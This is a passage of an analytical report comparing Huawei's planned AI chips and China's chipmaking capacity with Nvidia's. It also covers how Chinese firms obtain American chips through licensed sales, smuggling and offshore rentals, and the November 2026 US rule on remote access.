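| 2030 | Ascend 990 | Unknown | Feynman or its successor | Unknown |

The performance ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips will fluctuate depending on which company released a new one last, but the number of years Huawei trails by is steadier. The Ascend 970 should roughly match Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would be about four years behind in 2028, as it is today.

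Very little of Huawei's planned improvement can come from smaller transistors. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 node as the 950, and the 970 to move to N+4, which fits only 20% more transistors into the same area. If everything else stayed the same, a chip four times as fast as the 950 would need 3.3 times as much logic silicon, or about 2,700 mm², which is nearly seven dies of the size Huawei uses now.

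Putting seven dies in one package is hard because one bad connection can ruin the whole package. If the factory attached each die or memory stack successfully 98% of the time, a package with two dies and four stacks would work 89% of the time, but one with seven dies and eight stacks would work only 74% of the time. Each failure would also waste more good silicon. Meanwhile, TSMC is enlarging its packages from 5.5 times the maximum area of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so Nvidia can add silicon in the same way.

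On September 17, 2026, after Epoch AI had built its model, Huawei moved the release of the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027, and the 970 and 980 are still due in 2028 and 2029. For most of 2027, Nvidia's lead in single-chip speed would therefore be about 9x instead of the 17.5x Epoch AI expected.

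The new date has less effect on total output, because the supply of HBM limits how many of these chips Huawei can make. If the 960DT has twice the memory of the 950DT as well as twice the speed, the same supply of HBM provides the same computing power as before. If it has no more memory, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM could double, to perhaps 2% of Nvidia's, as the new chip replaces the old one.

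An earlier launch also doesn't guarantee that Huawei will produce many chips. Its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, did not explain how the company would expand production, and Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components. Even the state-run Global Times quoted a Chinese economist, Liu Gang, warning that good chip architecture isn't enough if manufacturing capacity can't keep up (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

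### Stacking logic

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers hold up to twice as many in the same footprint. Signals can also take a short vertical path to the other layer instead of a long wire across the die, so they arrive sooner and need fewer buffers, the small circuits that restore a signal along the way.

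HBM makers traditionally join memory layers with tiny solder bumps. These are too large and too far apart for logic, where a single circuit may need many connections between layers. Huawei therefore uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies directly. The pads must line up very precisely, and a speck of dust between the surfaces can ruin the bond.

The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that went on sale in September 2026. Photographs of the chip show two stacked dies of about 121 mm² each, the Chinese technology site IT Home reported in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. Huawei claims 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, up from 155 million in its previous chip. The 155 million figure is well above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner gave for N+3, so Huawei's numbers are more useful for tracking its progress than for comparing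 it with TSMC.

The chip may not have much folded logic. One die appears to do the computing, while the other is mostly cache and input/output circuits, according to Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. The chip is good evidence that Huawei can bond two dies in a commercial product, but weaker evidence that it can split logic between layers, which matters more for an AI chip.

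Huawei also says that the new processor core uses 41% less power at the same performance. Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured this with the new chip running at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage:

(2.5 / 2.75) × (0.9 / 1.1)² ≈ 0.61

The slower clock and lower voltage would therefore account for a saving of about 39% on their own. The benefit of the new design was that it let Huawei do the same work at those lower settings.

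### Small stacks and large stacks

An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone processor. If a factory bonds two whole wafers together, it can't choose which dies end up on top of each other, and a defect in either one ruins the stack. The yield formula then becomes

stack yield = exp(−defect density × die area × number of layers)

The table applies it to the defect density from Epoch AI's example, 0.0026 per mm², and assumes that the bonding itself never fails.

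| Die area | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 800 mm² (the largest AI dies) | 12% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

About half of the small two-layer stacks would work, but fewer than one in sixty of the largest ones would. Splitting 800 mm² of logic into two layers of 400 mm² gives the same yield as printing it as a single die, because the total area exposed to defects is the same. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones. That requires placing each die individually, and bonding failures would then waste dies that had passed testing.

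Heat is another problem, because heat from a buried layer has to pass through the layer above it. This is worse for AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts, than for phone processors, which draw perhaps 10. Huawei therefore plans to use several generations of phone chips to improve the process before it introduces the first stacked AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030.

By then Nvidia should have been selling stacked chips for two years. Epoch AI expects Feynman, due in 2028, to combine two layers of logic made on TSMC's 1.6 nm node, with more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. That year's Ascend chips will have one layer with about 137 million.

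Huawei's most ambitious target is to reach 400 million transistors per square millimeter in its Kirin chips in 2031, a density it compares to that of a 1.4 nm node. It expects density to rise slowly before then, to 292 million by 2030. Two layers of its current logic can't hold more than about 310 million, so Huawei would need a third layer, denser circuits or both, and it has not explained which. Even if it succeeds, the chip would use more power and cost more than one made on a real 1.4 nm node.

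Huawei also hopes to bond memory directly onto the logic die. The arithmetic a die can do grows with its area, but today its connections to memory sit along its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges. If memory were bonded to the face of the die, the room for connections would also grow with area.

### China's strength in packaging

Stacking suits China because its packaging industry is strong and it can still buy most of the machines. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding to make flash memory, and Samsung licensed YMTC's bonding patents in February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Qualcomm will license Huawei's LogicFolding patents, Downing writes, citing Bloomberg. Foreign companies this large have little reason to pay for a poor copy of their own technology. But flash memory runs cool and tolerates defects, so YMTC's experience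 will only partly help Huawei.

US export controls don't cover the machines that bond whole wafers, which EV Group makes, or those that bond individual dies, where Besi leads. According to Epoch AI, they also don't cover the tools for cutting wafers, temporarily gluing them to carriers and checking the alignment of bonds. They do cover machines that fill vertical holes in the silicon with copper, and some of the machines that etch those holes. The copper columns carry signals and power through a die, and stacks of three or more layers may need many more of them than stacks of two. Huawei can therefore buy most of what it needs to stack two layers, but it may have trouble stacking more.

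Besi's sales suggest that Chinese companies are preparing for hybrid bonding. China's share of Besi's revenue rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The customers may have been making other products, and Besi doesn't report how many of its bonders went to Huawei's suppliers. The Chinese toolmaker Naura also presented a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

### Connecting thousands of chips

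Huawei can compensate for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 chips with a fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will connect 8,192 chips, and its successor will connect 15,488. Nvidia plans to connect 576 in 2028. The Straits Times reports that Huawei says clusters of up to 100,000 chips will soon be possible.

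A SuperPoD with 8,192 Ascend 950s has the same peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic as about 17 Nvidia racks with B300 chips:

(8,192 × 2) / (72 × 13.5) ≈ 17

The networks work differently, though. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data to any of the others at full speed at the same time. CloudMatrix 384 can do this too, but Huawei can't build such a network for 8,192 chips. Instead, it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight of these groups in a SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips have fast links, but data for distant chips must pass through several shared connections that may be congested.

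Huawei advertises the equivalent of 1 TB per second of network bandwidth in each direction for every chip in a SuperPoD. A chip can send data into the network at that rate, but the data may reach a chip at the other end at a much lower rate. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the bisection bandwidth, which is the rate at which half of the chips can send data to the other half. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how well a SuperPoD would train a large model.

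Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. They consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over many chips gives the model more memory and each chip less to do. The chips exchange many tiny messages, so low-bandwidth links do less harm. The software still has to keep most of the traffic local.

Large systems don't solve the shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates 320,000 Ascend 950DTs for 2026, enough to fill only 39 SuperPoDs. Connecting thousands of chips also takes many more switches and optical parts, which use power and break down. Nvidia had manufacturing problems even with its 72-chip racks.

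### The software problem

Huawei's CANN software, first released in 2018, is the counterpart to CUDA, which developers use to run programs on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. Even with their help, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia.

Ascend chips have improved since then. The 950 can run code written in CUDA's style, which earlier Ascend chips couldn't. Huawei has also open-sourced much of CANN and is making its chips work with PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building AI models.

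CANN most needs demanding users. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults as they pushed it to its limits, and Nvidia then fixed those faults in the software or its next chip. Chinese AI companies could do the same for Huawei. They are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to get as much as possible out of each chip. Many also publish their models and might share technical details more freely than American companies do.

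This may be starting with inference, which means running finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But Chinese AI companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia chips, so Huawei gets less practice with training, which is harder.

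Better software could get much more out of Huawei's existing chips, but it wouldn't raise Huawei's 4% share measured in H100-equivalents, which ignore software. With perfect software, that 4% would be as useful as 4% of Nvidia's output.

### When could China have EUV?

All of these plans assume that SMIC has no EUV machines. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, 2025) cites people with knowledge of the project who described a prototype EUV machine completed in Shenzhen in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, using parts salvaged from older equipment or bought second-hand. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that it still had not done so by August 2026.

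An EUV machine fires a laser at molten tin 50,000 times a second. This turns the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light, which a series of mirrors guides to the wafer. The mirrors are the main obstacle. ASML gets its optics from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make a mirror, and the Chinese team has struggled to find comparable optics.

The light source is also a problem. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, recently presented a 15-watt prototype, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. That is far less than commercial production requires, according to Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. A weak source makes every exposure slower, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial version in three to five years.

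Estimates of when China will succeed vary widely, partly because they refer to different achievements:

| Source | Date | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government goal | 2028 | The prototype makes working chips |
| People close to the project | 2030 | The prototype makes working chips |
| Langdao Silex | 2029 to 2031 | Its light source is ready for commercial use |
| Experts cited by Jo | After 2036 | China has a viable EUV machine |

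A prototype that can make one working chip still needs years of development before a factory can run it all day. ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV came in 2019. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* thinks China is now where ASML was in 2004. At ASML's pace, China would need another 15 years to produce commercial chips with its own EUV machines, until about 2041.

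China should develop EUV faster than ASML did. ASML didn't know whether EUV would work, whereas China can copy a successful design and has hired people who helped create it. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the machine was technically feasible and that only the timing was uncertain. The mid-to-late 2030s seem a reasonable but uncertain guess for production machines.

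Public announcements are poor evidence of progress. Jo reports that Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. State-funded projects also need to show results. Huawei's Richard Yu has confirmed that China is developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

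### Chinese DUV machines

China is closer to making its own DUV machines. By July 2026 it had begun to produce immersion machines, the most advanced kind, which print finer lines by placing water between the lens and the wafer. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial use. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. By comparison, ASML shipped 131 in 2025.

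These machines also contain important Japanese parts, and they are less reliable than ASML's. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the leading model uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If China can replace these parts, it could keep expanding its factories to make more chips, though not denser ones, even if foreign companies stopped selling it DUV machines altogether.

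SMIC can still increase transistor density with DUV, but at a growing cost. Lithography expert Chris Mack says in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that the industry usually estimates that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper than four or more. Designers can leave more space between features to allow for misalignment, but this makes the dies larger, so fewer fit on each wafer. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly half of TSMC's density through 2030 as both companies move to newer nodes.

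### After 2030

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 already depends on the Ascend 980, a chip that Huawei has barely described. The estimate assumes that the chip will have 384 GB of memory and eight times the speed of the 950. No comparable estimate exists for 2035, but simple arithmetic shows roughly how fast China would have to grow.

In the optimistic case with no growth at Nvidia after 2028, Huawei's output in 2030 is 15% of Nvidia's. If that ratio then rose by half every year, Huawei would catch up in about 2035. If it rose by only a fifth each year, Huawei would catch up in about 2040. A starting ratio of 4%, which is closer to what happens if Nvidia keeps doubling its output, would push those dates back to about 2038 and 2048.

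Huawei could gain ground quickly if TSMC found it much harder to shrink transistors further, if Nvidia's customers stopped buying so many chips, or if China invested far more than its companies now plan. But Nvidia can stack dies and enlarge packages too, and its memory suppliers will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories by 2030. Without EUV machines, Huawei would have to make up for its less dense logic with many more wafers and more complicated packages. Even if China had an EUV machine ready for production in 2035, it would still need many more of them and factory staff who know how to use them, so it might not make large numbers of AI chips with EUV until the end of the 2030s.

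## How do Chinese firms get American chips?

Chinese AI companies can't wait until the late 2030s for Chinese chips as good as Nvidia's, so they buy American chips under licence, buy them from smugglers, and rent them in data centres outside China. By the end of 2025, smuggled chips provided roughly a third of the AI computing power in China, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other two sources shrank in November 2026, when the US government restricted renting and, a day later, Nvidia said it had stopped licensed sales.

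### Licensed sales

China once bought most of its AI chips legally from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million chips to China in 2024, compared with 200,000 Ascend 910Bs from Huawei. Most of the Nvidia chips were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to stay within export limits.

Nvidia designed the H20 after BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. The chip kept Nvidia's fast memory but lost most of its arithmetic speed. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, which Epoch AI counts as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents:

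$18 billion / 220,000 ≈ $82,000 per H100-equivalent

By comparison, the servers in the largest smuggling prosecution so far cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's prices. Buying the H20 still made sense for Chinese companies because its fast memory made it good at generating chatbot responses.

In April 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which halted sales. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume. During this pause, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

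On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip. The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. The Commerce Department put the decision into a regulation on January 13, 2026, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). Officials would review each application individually, subject to security conditions. Sales to China could not exceed 50% of the volume sold to American customers, and a US laboratory had to test the chips before they went to China.

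The US government also takes 25% of the chips' value through a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips enter the United States, where the tariff applies, before going to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). They probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Washington approved ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Tech Times reported that none had received any by mid-May 2026. Deliveries began after that, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. But on November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its revenue forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

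Beijing may be a large part of the reason. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion for the quarter fit the smaller of these numbers better than the larger one. Nvidia's newer B300 costs about $40,000, and the H200 should cost less, so $2.4 billion would pay for roughly 60,000 H200s or more, about as many as six companies with 10,000 chips each would have. But 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion even at $20,000 each, five times those sales. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in another quarter, or it may not have sold all of the chips in Hong Kong yet. Reuters' sources may also have been wrong about the number.

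### What 600,000 H200s are worth

If the number is right, Beijing is refusing a lot of computing power. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, since the unit ignores memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, so

600,000 / 880,000 ≈ 0.68

The chips in Hong Kong are therefore equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year, or about eight months of production.

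That comparison is generous to Huawei, because it includes the Ascend 950PR, which has no HBM. Huawei's other chips come to 500,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the stock in Hong Kong. China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and the H200s would have added about 30% to that.

Beijing's refusal makes more sense as industrial policy. TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The article also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks China has grown more confident that it can supply itself. Huawei already has more demand for its chips than it can meet, but it also needs demanding customers to help improve its software. Those customers would probably prefer an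 H200.

The Trump administration did not agree to Nvidia's request to sell its best chips, the Blackwells, to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. So Chinese companies that wanted Blackwells had to buy smuggled ones or rent them abroad.

### How large is the smuggling?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, more than half of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. These figures cover finished chips and servers, so they leave out the smuggled HBM that Huawei puts into its own chips.

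The estimate blends two calculations. In one, Epoch AI lists the known allegations from 2024 and 2025, then adjusts for false claims and undiscovered cases. The listed allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power.

The larger case involves the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, containing about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment states that $510 million of them reached China in April and May 2025. Other passages suggest that prosecutors think at least half of the $2.5 billion total ended up there.

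The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The missing 50,000 chips, most of them Blackwells, would equal the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. This is much weaker evidence than an indictment, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

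The estimate depends even more on how much smuggling remains undiscovered. If every listed allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents if the list covered 80% of all smuggling, and 2.8 million if it covered 10%. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either, and no one has the data to tell which. With doubtful allegations discounted, this calculation gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

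The other calculation starts from the Chinese market, where journalists have interviewed sellers and seen contracts and chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by what each one sells in a year. It estimates that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and that a typical seller might handle about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Because both numbers are so uncertain, the result has a very wide range, with a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an upper end of 2.3 million.

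Two other groups have published estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote the earliest for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and concluded that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had entered China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversions.

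| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | | | 13,000 to 599,000 (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, the others have probably repeated part of the mistake. Some of CNAS's evidence was also thin. CNAS (2025) reports that Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

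Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

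C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, looked for individual transactions instead. In six months of Chinese procurement records, it found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. It also found 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million in trade data from 2023 to 2025. These sums are tiny compared with the billions in the other estimates, but C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, and it thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher. Its findings are better evidence of who buys smuggled chips than of how many are smuggled. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

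### Enforcement

American investigators have trouble reaching the buyers, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. They have to catch the sellers and middlemen outside China, usually after the chips have gone. A case involving the company Hao Global ended in a plea deal, but 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

Other countries have begun to intercept shipments. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The shipment was worth $13 million, about 0.4% of the $3.2 billion gap in the customs records.

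A late prosecution can still be very useful, because investigators who catch a repeat offender often learn about years of earlier shipments and can shut down the route. Epoch AI thinks the break-up of several large operations may have since reduced smuggling, but its estimate stops at the end of 2025.

Demand for smuggled chips also depends on what Chinese companies can buy legally. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July 2025, while the US was blocking H20 sales. But the most popular chips were Blackwells, which Chinese companies couldn't buy legally even when H20 sales were allowed.

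### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

On November 12, 2026, the research group Unemployment Labs published a study of which chips Chinese companies had used to train their models. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so the study did not need inside sources. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, found signs of Blackwell chips in six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

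The method relies on the random numbers that developers fill a model with before training it. A formula called Philox generates these numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. But the chip splits the work among its processor cores, so the number of cores affects where in the model each number ends up.

Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 of these cores, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Each core runs 2,048 threads at once when it fills a large model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. A Hopper chip therefore divides the numbers among 270,336 threads (132 × 2,048), a B200 among 303,104, and a GB200 among 311,296, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of numbers on each.

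Training then changes the weights, but a few rows barely move. DePue looked for these rows and tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip configuration to find which reproduced them, according to the Vietnamese site Soha in *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched the B200 or B300. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro and Ling-3.1-flash matched the GB200 or GB300.

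He also ran the calculation on real chips. A B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows he tested from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them to the last bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. The group then tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it identified the hardware correctly every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026).

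Specially configured AMD chips could in principle leave the same pattern. The researchers ruled them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considered them very unlikely for the other five models. China can't legally import those AMD chips either.

The evidence is strong that someone set up at least DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Blackwell chips. It is weaker that Blackwells did the training, because a company could create a model's random starting numbers on one machine and train it on another. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports the study's conclusion that the pattern "supports, without proving" that Blackwells also trained the models. That inference seems reasonable, since there would be little point in getting Blackwells only to generate random numbers.

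The weights can't show where the chips were or how the company got access to them. They also can't distinguish between types of Hopper chip. The latest models that DePue tested from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match Hopper. The chips could have been H800s, which Nvidia was allowed to sell to China until late 2023, or H100s, which it wasn't.

Outside verification is limited so far. DePue says that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results. By mid-November, his public code covered only five sets of weights, which didn't include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by then.

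The researchers also estimate that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. They value some of these clusters at $200 million to $300 million, or about $70,000 per chip, which implies roughly 3,000 to 4,000 chips. They say they are not confident in these numbers, because they can't confirm their assumptions from the models' weights.

US officials have made more specific claims without publishing their evidence. One told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells believed to be in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Those chips would have been in China illegally. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the American chips before the release, but if DePue is right, it evidently failed to do so. In July 2026, the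 White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. Using the chips in Thailand may have been legal.

### Why renting abroad was lawful

Export controls cover goods, software and technology. A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia receives none of these. It sends its data and programs to the data centre over the internet and gets back the results, while the chip stays in Malaysia. For years BIS advised that its regulations didn't cover computing capacity sold as a service, because the provider wasn't shipping anything to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

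In October 2023, BIS prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule clearly barred a Chinese company from buying Nvidia chips for its own data centre in Singapore. But BIS did not say whether a chip owned by a Malaysian company and used to serve a Chinese customer was also "for" that customer, and the industry assumed it wasn't.

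When BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned that training AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning gave data centres a reason to ask their customers more questions, but it didn't ban them from training models for Chinese companies.

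This led to a boom in data-centre construction in South-East Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data-centre owners with Chinese customers had an obvious reason to rent out chips rather than smuggle them, because renting seemed to be legal.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

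The volume of offshore rentals is harder to estimate than that of smuggling. Epoch AI leaves rentals out of its smuggling figures, and import statistics show where the chips are but not who uses them. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Epoch AI's data put Malaysia's imports at 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Some of those chips serve Malaysian or American customers, and others may have gone on to China. The import figure also needs checking, because Fernholz says Epoch AI estimated that two million chips were smuggled, while the median estimate in Epoch AI's own report is 466,000.

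Individual deals are better documented. The Wall Street Journal reported that 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, worth more than $2.5 billion, were meant for ByteDance. That would be 80,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of what Huawei plans to make in 2026. A few rentals of this size would amount to several times the H200s that Nvidia sold to China in its latest quarter, and the chips would be better.

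Renting has drawbacks for Chinese companies because their data leaves the country and a foreign government can cut off their access at short notice. A server smuggled into China keeps working even if BIS changes its rules.

### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies worldwide, and it also covers access by companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese and by companies from Macau and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the fullest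 summary.

BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758

The limit is therefore about 750 H100s or H200s, or a little over 300 Blackwells. A start-up can stay below that, but training a leading model would exceed it if Unemployment Labs is roughly right that this takes thousands of Blackwells. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between buildings.

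The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre starts to serve Chinese companies above the limit, its owner needs a licence, even if the original shipment didn't need one. Data centres that already had such customers have until about February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. BIS will consider each application individually, so it could approve some of these contracts. It will accept public comments until January 19, 2027, and could change the rule afterwards.

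Chip sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre operator can't or won't say whether Chinese companies own or control its clients, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued for such checks on the grounds that the US government can't otherwise know how China uses computing power. The rule also requires a licence when a data centre uses the chips to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

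BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, provided the data centre notifies the agency. This could matter to ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommending videos. Someone will have to check that chips rented for recommendations aren't also used to train chatbots.

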